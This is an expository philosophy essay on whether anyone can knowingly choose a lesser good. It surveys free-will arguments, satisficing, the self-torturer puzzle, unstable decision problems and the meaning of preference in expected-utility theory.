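Baur (2005), in *Incommensurable Goods, Alternative Possibilities, and the Self-Refutation of the Self-Refutation of Determinism*, summarises how Boyle applied the argument from the greater good to free will. If a person could compare two options by a common standard, they would only have to calculate which offered more, and the calculation would settle what they did. Boyle concludes that genuine choice, and the moral responsibility that goes with it, requires options that people can't compare in this way.

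This assumes that responsibility requires alternatives, which Harry Frankfurt denied. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something and will interfere, perhaps by manipulating his brain, if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never interferes. Jones seems responsible for his action, although he couldn't have done anything else. Boyle replies that Jones must at least *believe* that he has alternatives. Baur objects that this begs the question, because Frankfurt denies that responsibility requires alternatives of any kind, including imaginary ones. Baur prefers Robert Kane's reply that if nothing determines Jones's choice in advance, Black can't know what Jones will choose until it is too late to interfere.

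The dispute with Frankfurt is about responsibility, and its outcome doesn't affect what reasons people have. Even if Jones can be responsible without having alternatives, that doesn't give anyone a reason to watch the dull film rather than the good one.

Koons asks how much incomparability freedom would require if it did require alternatives. He suggests several ways in which people could be free even if most options were comparable:

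- Perhaps only a few life-shaping choices are free, as Kane thinks, and most everyday choices follow from the character that those choices formed.
- Perhaps people are often free because they don't know which option is better. In that case, the options only need to seem incomparable to them.
- People must always decide when to stop deliberating, and this is a gamble, because further thought might turn up something important. To weigh a gamble, they need to know how much better one outcome is than another, and a mere ranking of outcomes doesn't tell them.
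- Perhaps people are free because they could have attended to different features of their options. This is close to Aquinas's view that reason can dwell on either the good or the bad side of any ordinary thing.

The last suggestion doesn't help explain akrasia, because people who could have seen sleep as better but didn't are not acting against their judgment.

### The mayor and the larger bribe

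Pruss has also considered what happens when the reasons for an option become stronger. His paper *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* (2012) borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Curley Smith, a mayor, freely accepts a bribe of $35,000 to stop opposing a bill. It seems obvious that he would also have accepted $36,000. There are exceptions, such as a heavier penalty for bribes above $35,000, or a method of laundering money that works only for the smaller sum. Setting these aside, Pruss generalises from the example to what he calls the Domination Principle. In outline, if someone would freely choose an option in one situation, they would also freely choose it in a similar situation where

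- every consideration in its favour is at least as strong,
- no consideration against it is stronger, and
- at least one consideration has shifted in its favour.

Pruss defends the principle by asking what it means to choose something *because of* the considerations in its favour. He thinks it makes no sense to say that Curley took the bribe because of the money if he would have refused it had the case for taking it been stronger.

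He uses the principle to argue that God could have ensured that free creatures never did wrong. Suppose Eve has one free choice in her life, between eating an apple and dancing a jig, and takes no pleasure in disobedience as such. If she would dance when God forbids the apple, God can forbid the apple. If she would eat the apple despite that ban, the principle implies that she would also eat it if God forbade the jig instead, so God can forbid the jig. In both cases she chooses freely and does nothing wrong.

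In *Domination and the Free Will Defense*, Speak (2015) rejects the principle. Suppose Curley's original decision was very close because he was torn between personal gain and morality, and the exact price made no difference to him. An extra $1,000 adds to the gain, but it need not help him decide whether to act on gain or on morality. He might have taken $35,000 but refused $36,000. Speak compares him to someone who has promised to pick up a friend at the airport and is then offered free concert tickets. If that person is undecided, adding free hot dogs at the concert may not affect the decision.

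This also answers Pruss's point about acting because of considerations, since Curley would be refusing the $36,000 because of moral considerations. Pruss's weaker version of the principle, on which the person would *probably* make the same choice, is also doubtful if Curley's decision was nearly even. Speak is more sympathetic to the idea that some improvement would always be large enough to guarantee the choice, but he replies that such an improvement might take away the freedom that matters morally. For example, it might take a threat to Curley's family to guarantee that he accepted.

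Pruss and Speak disagree about whether a person would choose the same option again once it had improved, not about whether someone could choose the worse of two options offered together. If a briber offers a choice of $35,000 or $36,000, Curley's scruples may give him a reason to refuse both, but they give him no reason to take the smaller bribe unless he thinks it is less wrong. So Speak's reply, even if correct, doesn't show how anyone could have a reason to choose a dominated option.

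### Options on a par

If accepting and refusing the bribe were exactly equally good for Curley, an extra $1,000 should break the tie. Chang's work on hard choices helps to explain why it might not. In *Hard Choices*, she imagines someone choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, when all that matters is which tastes better to that person right now. She calls her reasoning the small-improvement argument:

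1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
3. The pie with whipped cream still doesn't taste better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet tasted equally good, anything that tasted better than the plain pie would also taste better than the sorbet.
5. So the plain pie and the sorbet don't taste equally good, and neither tastes better than the other.

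Chang chose desserts because people are authorities on what tastes better to them. It would be odd to say there was a correct answer about the sorbet that the person tasting it hadn't discovered. If one dollop of cream makes too little difference to notice, she says we can add a second dollop and some cinnamon.

Joseph Raz used a similar argument, about a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, to show that some options are incomparable. Chang thinks options like these are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her argument using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal. A series of sculptors could start with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and end with someone who is clearly less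 creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

Several philosophers doubt this reasoning, which resembles the paradox that removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague, so it may be neither true nor false that the pie tastes better than the sorbet. Philosophers have proposed many counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on, but others prefer the same view because it needs no new relation between values. Donald Regan holds that, of any two things, one is better unless they are exactly equal.

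A person who takes the sorbet when it is on a par with the pie isn't choosing a lesser good, because neither is lesser. But options that offer different things can still be compared. The pie and the sorbet can be on a par while a third dessert is better than both. The plain pie is also worse than the pie with cream, assuming that the person likes cream and loses nothing by having it. Someone could swap the pie with cream for the sorbet, and later the sorbet for the plain pie, and end up with a dominated dessert even though neither swap was for a worse one. The same pattern appears in money-pump arguments about incomplete preferences.

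### Does akrasia need more than one value?

David Wiggins thinks that differences between values make akrasia coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that people's desires and evaluations come from varied sources, so an agent can be attracted to a value that isn't the one to pursue at that moment. The enjoyment of the film doesn't make up for any of the lost sleep, but it is still attractive. Martha Nussbaum has also linked akrasia to values that have no common measure. On this view, akrasia seemed impossible to Socrates because he treated every good as an amount of pleasure.

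Michael Stocker disagrees that akrasia requires a second value. He thinks a single value can attract people in different ways, and he contrasts "a languorous lesser pleasure and a piquant better pleasure". For example, someone might be sure that a witty play would be more pleasant than a long bath, but feel drawn to the bath. Both options offer pleasure, and the akrasia comes from a gap between what the person judges and what they feel.

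Wiggins could reply that languor and piquancy are two different things the person cares about. Whether he is right depends on why the person wants languor. If they want it for its own sake, the bath offers something the play doesn't, even though the play is better overall. If they want it only because it is pleasant, the bath offers less of the one thing they want, like hot chocolate at 100 against ice cream at 150. They may still feel drawn to the bath, and Stocker is right that they could act on that feeling, but the feeling isn't a reason to prefer the bath.

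Boyle and his colleagues would accept this, since they agree that emotion can lead someone to choose an option they have no reason to choose. Akrasia itself therefore doesn't require plural values. But to have a *reason* to take the worse option over the better one, an agent must care about more than one thing, or at least about more than one aspect of the same thing.

### What an agent can have a reason to choose

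The argument from the greater good doesn't apply to outweighed options. The person who watches the good film instead of sleeping has a reason to do so, though a weaker one, and so does Sam if the wine gives him some comfort that abstaining wouldn't.

The argument succeeds for dominated options. If the agent knows that the good film offers everything they care about in the dull one, and more, they have no reason to choose the dull one instead. They could still choose it intentionally. For example, they might have a reason to watch something, find the dull film mildly entertaining, and put it on out of habit. The habit would explain why they chose that film, but it would not be a reason for the choice.

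Real cases of this kind are hard to find, because almost any difference between two options can matter to someone. Koons quotes Finnis's remark that a beach holiday and a mountain holiday each have an appeal the other lacks. Similarly, the dull film might have an actor or a setting that the good one doesn't, in which case the good film would be better overall but wouldn't offer everything the dull one does. A clearer example would be the same film on two channels, one of which interrupts it with advertisements.

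An option that is better in some respect and worse in none may still not be better overall. Chang warns that dominance is a poor guide to betterness if there are organic unities, which are wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. A joke might make a solemn film funnier and leave the acting and photography as good as before, but spoil the film. Someone who preferred the version without the joke would have a good reason, although scoring each respect separately might not reveal it.

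Suppose someone knowingly watches the film on the channel with advertisements, though the advertisements don't improve it. If they say they couldn't be bothered to change the channel, they were saving effort. If they say they wanted to prove they could do something pointless, they resemble Grisez's malicious egoist, who found an extra good in someone else's loss. Either answer makes the choice easier to understand, but it also means the option offered something the other lacked, and so was not dominated.

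## Is it ever rational to take less than the best?

Knowingly watching a film with advertisements when another channel is showing it without them doesn't seem rational. But people often take less than the best and think themselves sensible, as when they accept a decent offer on a house or buy shoes in the second shop they try. Philosophers have defended such choices on several grounds, and some of the defences concern people who don't judge the option they choose to be worse.

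### Stopping a search

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon popularised the term "satisficing" for searching until one finds an option that is good enough and then stopping. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) explains that Simon meant this as an account of how people with limited powers of reasoning actually behave. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that it can also be rational. He compares satisficing with a more calculating rule, which takes the cost of searching into account. In slightly adapted form, a person following the calculating rule stops when

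$$P \times G - C < 0$$

where $P$ is the probability that further searching will turn up something better, $G$ is how much better it would be than the best option so far, and $C$ is the cost of looking.

Suppose someone selling a house has an offer of $200,000 that will stay open, and sees a 30 per cent chance that waiting another week would bring an offer of $210,000. The expected gain from waiting is 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000. If the week would cost $4,000 in mortgage payments and worry, waiting has an expected net loss of $1,000, so the seller should accept now. If it would cost only $1,000, waiting has an expected net gain of $2,000, so the seller should wait. A satisficer who decided beforehand to take any offer above $195,000 accepts in both cases, and doesn't need to know the probability, the gain or the cost.

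In the second case, satisficing loses the seller an expected $2,000. But people rarely know these figures, and finding them out takes effort. Schmidtz points out that finding the best moment to stop comparing toothpastes could take more effort than the choice deserves. Someone who wants their life as a whole to go as well as possible will therefore satisfice in many parts of it.

The seller who accepts $200,000 has no better offer to turn down and thinks that ending the search is best, so this defence doesn't involve choosing what one currently judges to be a lesser good.

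### Declining a better offer

In his 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*, Michael Slote went further, claiming that a seller could rationally accept a satisfactory offer even if he could get a higher one by waiting a few days, at no cost or risk. The seller might simply be moderate in what he wants.

Schmidtz suspects this sounds reasonable only because turning down a good offer is risky in real life. To remove the risk, he imagines that offers of $200,000 and $210,000 arrive together and that the seller prefers the larger one. The seller can't justify taking the lower offer as satisfactory, because the higher offer is satisfactory too. Slote replies that rational people don't always need a reason for choosing one thing over another. A woman in a hurry may grab a blouse without being able to say why she took that one. Schmidtz agrees about the blouse, since looking for a reason would waste her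 time. But the seller already has a reason to prefer the higher offer and saves nothing by ignoring it.

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, thinks that this debate runs together two ways of choosing less than the best when one knows all the options and how they rank:

- **Motivated submaximisation:** the agent aims at as much of some good as possible, but accepts less because of a competing consideration, such as a promise or someone's rights.
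- **Satisficing, in Tucker's strict sense:** the agent aims, purely for its own sake, at a certain amount of the good that is less than the most available, and takes a worse option because it provides that amount.

Tucker argues that the usual defences of satisficing, including Slote's, support at most motivated submaximisation. For example, a seller might take the lower offer because it comes from a friend. The seller gets less money but probably thinks the sale is better overall. If so, the seller is in the same position as Julie, who pays more to go to Paris.

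Some cases of motivated submaximisation are harder to classify. Suppose a woman can do the most good for her own family or the most good for everyone else. She might agree that the second option is better overall but think that her ties to her family permit her to choose the first. If she chooses it, she knowingly takes a lesser good without acting against any judgment about what she ought to do. Davidson defines akrasia only in terms of judging an alternative "better", so his definition doesn't distinguish judging that an option is better from judging that one ought to choose it.

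Strict satisficing is more controversial. Tucker imagines someone choosing between a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being and one with 9,000,001. Nothing else is at stake, so the life with less well-being is a dominated option. Ben Bradley objects that choosing it would be gratuitous, because there is no reason not to do what is best.

Tucker replies that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. A reason *justifies* a choice if, when there are no opposing reasons, it makes that choice appropriate. A reason *requires* a choice if, when there are no opposing reasons, it makes any other choice inappropriate. For example, the pain of an operation requires a person to refuse it unless there is an opposing reason, such as that it would save the person's life. Tucker suggests that when someone is already well off, further improvements justify a choice but no longer require it. The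 extra unit justifies choosing the larger life but doesn't make it a mistake to choose the smaller one, whose 9 million units are reason enough to choose it.

In Pruss's terms, the 9 million units give no reason to choose the smaller life *rather than* the larger, which contains them too. Tucker agrees that they support both lives equally, and compares the choice to deciding whether to give 50 units of well-being to Joe or to Jack. But someone choosing between Joe and Jack has no reason to prefer either, whereas the larger life has an extra unit in its favour. Tucker's defence works only if that unit doesn't make it rationally required to choose the larger life. He objects that his opponents assume without argument that it does, but he doesn't argue that it doesn't.

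The case of the two written offers seems to support his opponents. It is hard to see the sense in refusing $10,000 that one wants and could have for nothing. If the seller has enough money and doesn't want any more, the higher offer isn't better in any respect the seller cares about, so the lower offer isn't a lesser good by the seller's own standards.

### When there is no best point

Some choices have no best option. Schmidtz borrows an example from John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always better to wait another day before drinking it. But never drinking it would be worst of all. Schmidtz thinks it is rational just to pick a day, such as New Year's Eve. The immortal can justify picking some day rather than waiting forever, even though there is no justification for choosing that day over the next.

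Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer produces a similar problem with a finite number of options. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference between them. Each week he may stay where he is or move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never move down. The choices might go as follows:

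1. At setting 0, he feels nothing. Setting 1 feels the same and pays $10,000, so he moves up.
2. At setting 300, he has $3 million and a nagging ache. Setting 301 feels the same and pays another $10,000, so he moves up.
3. At setting 700, he has $7 million and is in severe pain. Setting 701 feels no worse and pays another $10,000, so he moves up.
4. At setting 1,000, he has $10 million and is in agony. He would gladly give back all the money to return to 0, but he can't.

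He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle. Whatever setting he stops at, he prefers another.

Quinn's solution is that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he chooses setting 300, he must stop there, even though he will still prefer 301. The danger of ending up at 1,000 doesn't fully explain why he should refuse 301, because he could move to 301 and stop there instead. If Quinn is right, it can be rational to turn down an option one prefers at the time. It is less clear whether the man also acts against his better judgment, because he may think 301 better than 300 when he compares only those two, but still think it best to carry out his plan.

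Perhaps not every step is worth taking. Suppose the man would need $20 million to make up for the agony at setting 1,000. If the harms of the thousand steps add up to that, the average step does $20,000 worth of harm and pays only $10,000. Some steps must then do more harm than the payment makes up for, even if he can't tell which. So there may be a best setting, and he just doesn't know where it is. A defender of Quinn can answer that a pain is only as bad as it feels, and that neighbouring settings feel the same. But the man might notice a difference if he compared two neighbouring settings with a much lower one, which suggests that they don't feel exactly the same.

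*Optimization and Beyond* proposes that an agent whose ranking forms a cycle may treat all the options in the cycle as equally good and pick any of them. This lets the agent make a choice, but it seems too permissive for the self-torturer. All 1,001 settings belong to the cycle, so he could pick setting 1,000, even though he would give up a fortune to escape it.

Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, thinks that ordinary projects have a similar structure. Mary wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. At any moment, she would rather sing than run, and singing for another second would make no significant difference to her training. But if she always sings, she will never be ready for the race, which matters more to her than any amount of singing. Her goal is also vague, since no exact number of hours separates enough training from too little.

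Tenenbaum judges her conduct both at each moment and over the whole period. At each moment, it is rational for her to do what she most prefers, but she may also do something towards the marathon instead. Over the whole period, she must use that permission often enough to get ready. If she never trains, she has acted irrationally, even though she may not have made an irrational choice at any particular moment.

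Mary also can't pursue both ends without limit. She can settle the conflict by aiming at enough singing for someone who is training and enough training for someone who sings. Tenenbaum thinks there is then no greatest amount of singing compatible with the marathon, or at least none she could identify, so she can't aim at the maximum. In this sense, even a perfectly rational agent with unlimited time to calculate would have to satisfice. Schmidtz's house-hunter, by contrast, satisfices in one area to do as well as possible overall.

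This account explains why it can be rational for Mary to put on her running shoes when she would rather sing for another minute, but it doesn't justify taking the lower of two written offers. Tenenbaum calls that obviously irrational, other things being equal, because the seller has no competing project that the lower offer would serve. The account also requires that Mary have no precise exchange rate between singing and running. If she could say exactly how much singing a given chance of finishing the race was worth to her, the arithmetic that raised a problem for the self-torturer's steps would apply to hers too.

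### Mistaken judgments

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner, who has never harmed Huck. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two men ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong. In 1974, Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous among philosophers as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality.

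Huck's action is akratic only if it goes against his overall judgment, not just his idea of morality. Twain leaves open whether it does. Huck reflects afterwards that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides to do whatever comes handiest in future. But we can easily imagine a Huck who still thinks, all things considered, that he should have told the men the truth.

Nomi Arpaly's example of Emily removes the moral element. Emily has always thought it best to do a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy. The research doesn't use her talents, and the people who thrive in the programme are very unlike her. She notices these things, and they affect how she feels, but she doesn't take them into account when she thinks about her career. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she ought to stay. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts more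 rationally by leaving than she would by staying, because she has good reasons to leave and is responding to them.

Alison McIntyre and Robert Audi both argue that acting against one's better judgment need not be irrational. McIntyre argues that a judgment about what is best may leave out some of the agent's own reasons, and that reluctance to act on the judgment can be a sign of this. Audi argues that whether an action is rational depends on everything the agent believes and wants, including but not limited to the better judgment. If that judgment fits badly with the rest, an action that goes against it may fit better.

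Of the defences, this one most clearly involves an agent choosing what she currently judges to be the lesser good. Emily leaves while believing that staying would be better. Her choice is defensible because that belief is wrong and the evidence against it is already in her mind.

Emily's reasoning still seems defective. She should stop believing that she ought to stay if she has good reason to leave, and she should stay if she really ought to. Either way, she violates Davidson's principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best given all the reasons available to them. In *Rational Akrasia*, Brunero (2013) concludes that the arguments of Audi and others don't show that it can be rational to believe one ought to do something without intending to do it.

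Arpaly can accept much of this criticism. She needs to claim only that leaving is more rational than staying, given what Emily believes and wants. She can grant that Emily isn't fully rational while she misjudges her own situation. Someone who adds up a bill wrongly but pays the right amount on a hunch is in a similar position, provided the hunch isn't just luck. Emily's restlessness must therefore be a response to her reasons for leaving. If she would have quit any programme after a bad week, her impulse to leave was no more rational than her judgment that she should stay.

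Emily can't use this defence herself at the time. If she thought, "My restlessness shows that chemistry is wrong for me", she would no longer judge it best to stay, and quitting wouldn't be akratic. Agolli's AI agent is similar, because it benefits from an internal signal only while it can't consult that signal when it assesses its own reasoning. *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) also offers counterexamples to the claim that akratic *belief* is always irrational, although a belief can be rational without making it rational to act against one's judgment.

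### Knowing which option is best

Decision theorists have recently disagreed about whether people may always choose an option that they know to be their best. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, calls it a platitude that they may. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, rejects this claim. Both use "best" for the option with the highest actual value, which may differ from the option with the highest expected value.

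The dispute concerns unstable decisions, in which the right choice seems to depend on what the agent expects to choose. In one example, Amelia must take one of two envelopes, *a* or *b*. Yesterday her fairy godfather predicted which she would take. He put $1 in *a* if he predicted *a*, or $2 in *b* if he predicted *b*, and left the other envelope empty. Amelia is certain that he predicted correctly.

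In causal decision theory, an agent compares what each act would bring about, using her probabilities for facts that the act can't change, such as the contents of the envelopes. If Amelia is 80 per cent sure that she will take *a*, the expected value of *a* is 0.8 × $1 = $0.80 and that of *b* is 0.2 × $2 = $0.40, so according to the theory she should take *a*. If she is 80 per cent sure that she will take *b*, the values are $0.20 for *a* and $1.60 for *b*, so according to the theory she should take *b*.

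Several philosophers, including Gallow, prefer a rule whose recommendation doesn't change in this way, which Spencer names MaxRat. It ranks options by how much better than the alternative each would look to someone who was going to choose it. Envelope *a* would look better by $1 and *b* by $2, so under MaxRat Amelia should take *b* whatever she expects to do. But if she knows that she will take *a*, she can work out that *a* contains $1 and *b* is empty, so she knows that *a* is better. Under MaxRat she must still take *b*, and Spencer rejects the rule for that reason.

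Gallow accepts that MaxRat conflicts with the platitude, but argues that causal decision theory and Spencer's own theory conflict with it too. His example is Casey, who chooses between envelopes *c* and *d*. With one choice of numbers, the case works like this. If Casey's fairy godmother predicted *c*, she put $1 in *c* and nothing in *d*. If she predicted *d*, she put $100 in *d* and nothing in *c*. Casey is certain that she predicted correctly and 99 per cent sure that he will take *c*:

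$$EU(c) = 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

$$EU(d) = 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1$$

Under causal decision theory, the agent should take *d*. But if he is going to take *c*, and knowledge doesn't require complete certainty, he may know that *c* contains $1 and *d* is empty. It would then be irrational for him to take the envelope he knows is better.

Spencer would reply that Casey doesn't know this, because people can't know that one option is better if they expect more from the other. Gallow thinks this confuses ordinary expectation with the mathematical kind. Suppose Grant is 6 feet tall. Emilia is almost certainly 5 feet tall, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a growth ray has made her 200 feet tall. Her expected height is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 6.95 feet, yet it seems we can know that Grant is taller.

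The calculation also relies on the assumption that Casey is neutral about risk. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) shows that in some other unstable decisions, causal decision theory recommends a risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk. A risk-averse Casey might prefer the almost certain dollar. But as long as he gives the 1 per cent chance some weight, a large enough sum in *d* would restore the conflict.

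Even if Gallow is right, Casey's case doesn't show that someone can rationally and knowingly take the *worse* envelope. If Casey takes *d*, he was wrong to think that he would take *c*, so he never knew that *c* was better. Gallow's insurance example comes closer. Someone might know that they won't need a policy, and therefore that not buying it is best in terms of actual value, but still rationally buy it because of the small risk of a large loss. But this case is different, because the buyer judges that buying is the better choice given the risk.

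Another of Gallow's examples is harder to explain this way. If Imogen's fairy godfather predicted that she would take *i*, he put $10 in *j* and nothing in *i*. If he predicted *j*, he put $2 in *i* and $1 in *j*. On Spencer's theory, she should take *j*, roughly because people who take *j* get $1 and people who take *i* get nothing. But if Imogen knows that she will take *j*, she knows that *i* contains a dollar more. If she is 99 per cent sure of taking *j*, *i* also has the higher expected value, $1.98 against $1.09. So she may rank *i* above *j* in both actual and expected value, even though, if Spencer is right, she is rational only if she takes *j*. But if she accepts his theory, she also judges that she should choose *j*, so she isn't akratic when she takes it.

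## Can expected-utility theory describe an agent who chooses the worse?

So far we have assumed that the utilities in the late-night choice are 10 for sleep, 8 for the good film and 7 for the dull one. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind can describe anyone whose preferences are orderly enough. Their theorem is about preferences, not choice or goodness, so whether it can describe someone who watches the film while judging sleep better depends on what a preference is.

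### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is an option that leads to certain outcomes with known probabilities, such as an even chance of sleep or the dull film. (Sleep for certain also counts as a lottery.) The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
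- **Transitivity:** if the agent ranks sleep at least as high as the good film, and the good film at least as high as the dull one, then the agent ranks sleep at least as high as the dull film.
- **Continuity:** if the agent ranks the good film between the other two, then some lottery between sleep and the dull film is exactly as attractive as the good film for certain.
- **Independence:** if the agent ranks sleep at least as high as the good film, this stays true when each becomes the prize for heads in a coin toss that gives the dull film for tails. The shared outcome makes no difference.

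Continuity can hold even when one outcome is so terrible that the axiom sounds wrong. Many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, at a very small risk of being killed by a car. Whether a rational or highly capable agent must satisfy all four axioms is a separate dispute.

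An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, giving each outcome a number, such that for any lotteries $L$ and $M$

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \geq \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $L \succsim M$ means that the agent ranks $L$ at least as high as $M$, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $x_i$. In other words, the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility.

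The utilities come from the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the good film for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of sleep and a two-thirds chance of the dull film. If sleep has utility 10 and the dull film 7, the good film must have utility ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 7 = 8. Utilities of 1 for sleep, ⅓ for the good film and 0 for the dull film would describe the same preferences, because preferences don't fix the zero point or the size of the unit. So it is meaningless to say that sleep has 25 per cent more utility than the good film. But on either scale, the gap between sleep and the good film is twice the gap between the two films.

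The theorem doesn't settle what these numbers are, and Wedgwood distinguishes two views. For a formalist, the utilities only redescribe the agent's ranking, so they can't explain it. For a realist, the strength of a preference is a psychological fact, and the agent's ranking of lotteries is evidence of it. The theorem also doesn't settle why the agent has these preferences or whether the agent acts on them. An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still take the second-ranked option.

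The late-night choice comes out differently depending on what "preference" means:

| What a preference is | Utility of sleep | Utility of the good film | Does the film-watcher choose the option with more utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to choose | Lower | Higher | Yes, by definition |
| A mental state that normally causes choice | May be higher | May be lower | Not necessarily |
| A judgment about which is better | Higher | Lower | No |

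### Preference as choice

*Rational choice* uses a definition of the first kind, on which a person prefers A to B if they are disposed to take A when B is the only alternative. Someone who would watch the good film when the only alternative is sleep therefore prefers the film. A night owl who thinks the film is well worth a tired morning has the same preference as someone who would stay up for it despite thinking that a mistake. Utilities based on this definition therefore can't show which of them is akratic.

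This definition covers only choices between two options. In the same paper's example, someone always takes the larger of two amounts of wine, and so "prefers" two glasses to one, but would take exactly one glass if free to choose any amount. At a party, they are offered one glass and then, if they accept, a second. Once they have accepted the first, they must choose between one glass and two, so they take two. They end up with no wine or two glasses, never the one glass they would have picked at the start. If they foresee this, they will let the host limit them to one.

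This resembles the case of the Philippine savers who locked up their own money. It shows that we can use a definition based on choice and still find that a person is frustrating their own aims. But the evidence is a conflict between several choices, and an akratic agent can go wrong in a single choice.

Economists' use of revealed preference goes back to Paul Samuelson. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, explains that earlier economists had thought of utility as something like pleasure but had found no convincing way to measure it. In 1938, Samuelson proposed starting from people's observable choices and removing any "vestigial traces of the utility concept". His main requirement was consistency. If a shopper's choices reveal a preference for one bundle of goods over another, their other choices must not reveal the opposite. The wine drinker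 fails this test because they took two glasses when they could have taken one, and one when they could have taken two.

This approach has a good practical justification. An economist predicting how a tax will affect cigarette sales needs to know what smokers will buy, but may not need to know how many think they should quit. Wedgwood accepts that this notion of preference is useful in economics, but denies that it can support a theory of rationality, which has to be about people's real states of mind.

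Daniel Hausman objects that choices don't reveal an agent's preferences unless we also know the agent's beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, though he doesn't prefer death to life with her. Johanna Thoma, who defends revealed preference in economics, replies that economists can include beliefs in their descriptions of the options and still define preference by choice. Romeo would then be choosing between death and life without Juliet. This reply explains Romeo's choice but not the akratic film-watcher's, because the film-watcher has no false belief about either option.

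Ostapiuk criticises economists for assuming that people always do what is best for them, which rules out weakness of will. But defining preference as choice doesn't commit economists to that assumption. If "she prefers smoking" means only that she smokes when she could refrain, it leaves open whether smoking is good for her and whether she thinks it is. Economists go wrong if they define preference this way and then treat people's choices as evidence of what is best for them.

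Wedgwood also doubts that choices always produce a ranking that utilities could measure. Suppose someone can't rank a career in the army against one in the church, and so would accept either. If the army then also offers an otherwise identical post that pays $500 more, the original post is no longer acceptable, but the church still is. If preference is defined by which options a person would accept, this person now prefers the church to the original army post but didn't before, and no fixed pair of utilities can represent both facts.

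### Preference as a state of mind

In one everyday sense, to prefer one thing to another is to like it more. Wedgwood points out that likings are often mixed, which makes preference in this sense a doubtful candidate for the mental state behind choice. A person can be drawn to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* because it is illuminating and put off because it is 600 pages long. These mixed likings are not irrational, but they don't produce a single ranking of reading the book and leaving it on the shelf.

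A preference that utilities can measure must therefore combine a person's various likes and dislikes. It could be the overall strength of the person's motivation. In Mele's account of akrasia, the desire for the film might have a strength of 6.5 and the desire for sleep 6, although the agent values sleep more. If those strengths are utilities, the agent takes the option with more utility by watching the film, but acts against their judgment. The preference could also be a settled overall ranking that usually guides what people do. If that ranking puts sleep first, the agent takes the option with less utility.

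In the second case, the agent's preferences can still satisfy every axiom, so expected-utility theory can describe them correctly. The agent fails to choose according to those preferences, and the theorem doesn't cover the step from preference to choice. Using utilities to predict what this agent will do requires the further assumption that the agent acts on their preferences, which is false in this case.

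The economist Amartya Sen thought that people often choose against their preferences for a different reason. His 1977 paper "Rational Fools" distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone feel sick, their concern is sympathy, and helping to stop the torture may make them feel better. Their concern is commitment if hearing about it doesn't make them feel worse off but they think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it. Sen said that commitment involves "counterpreferential choice", because a committed person may choose something they expect to be worse for them than another available option.

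Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," he replies. The second boy says the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the smaller one. This would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one. But if he would have taken it only out of politeness, he would have been giving up something he wanted.

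Hausman replies that Sen uses "preference" too narrowly, to mean what people expect to benefit them. For Hausman, an agent's preference is a total ranking that "does not leave out anything that she regards as relevant" (quoted by Wedgwood). The polite boy cares about manners as well as apples. If he ranks taking the small apple politely above taking the large one rudely, he chooses what he prefers when he takes the small one. Expected-utility theory also allows for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilities need not be selfish, and that the description of an outcome can include the fact that the agent lied or broke a promise to bring it about.

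Hausman's usage seems better for explaining choices, since it puts all of a person's reasons into one ranking. Sen's main warning still holds, because a choice that reflects everything a person cares about may be a poor guide to that person's own welfare. But commitment isn't akrasia on either usage. The polite boy thinks taking the small apple is right, while the film-watcher thinks staying up is a mistake. A total ranking that includes manners, promises and fairness fits the boy's choice but not the film-watcher's.

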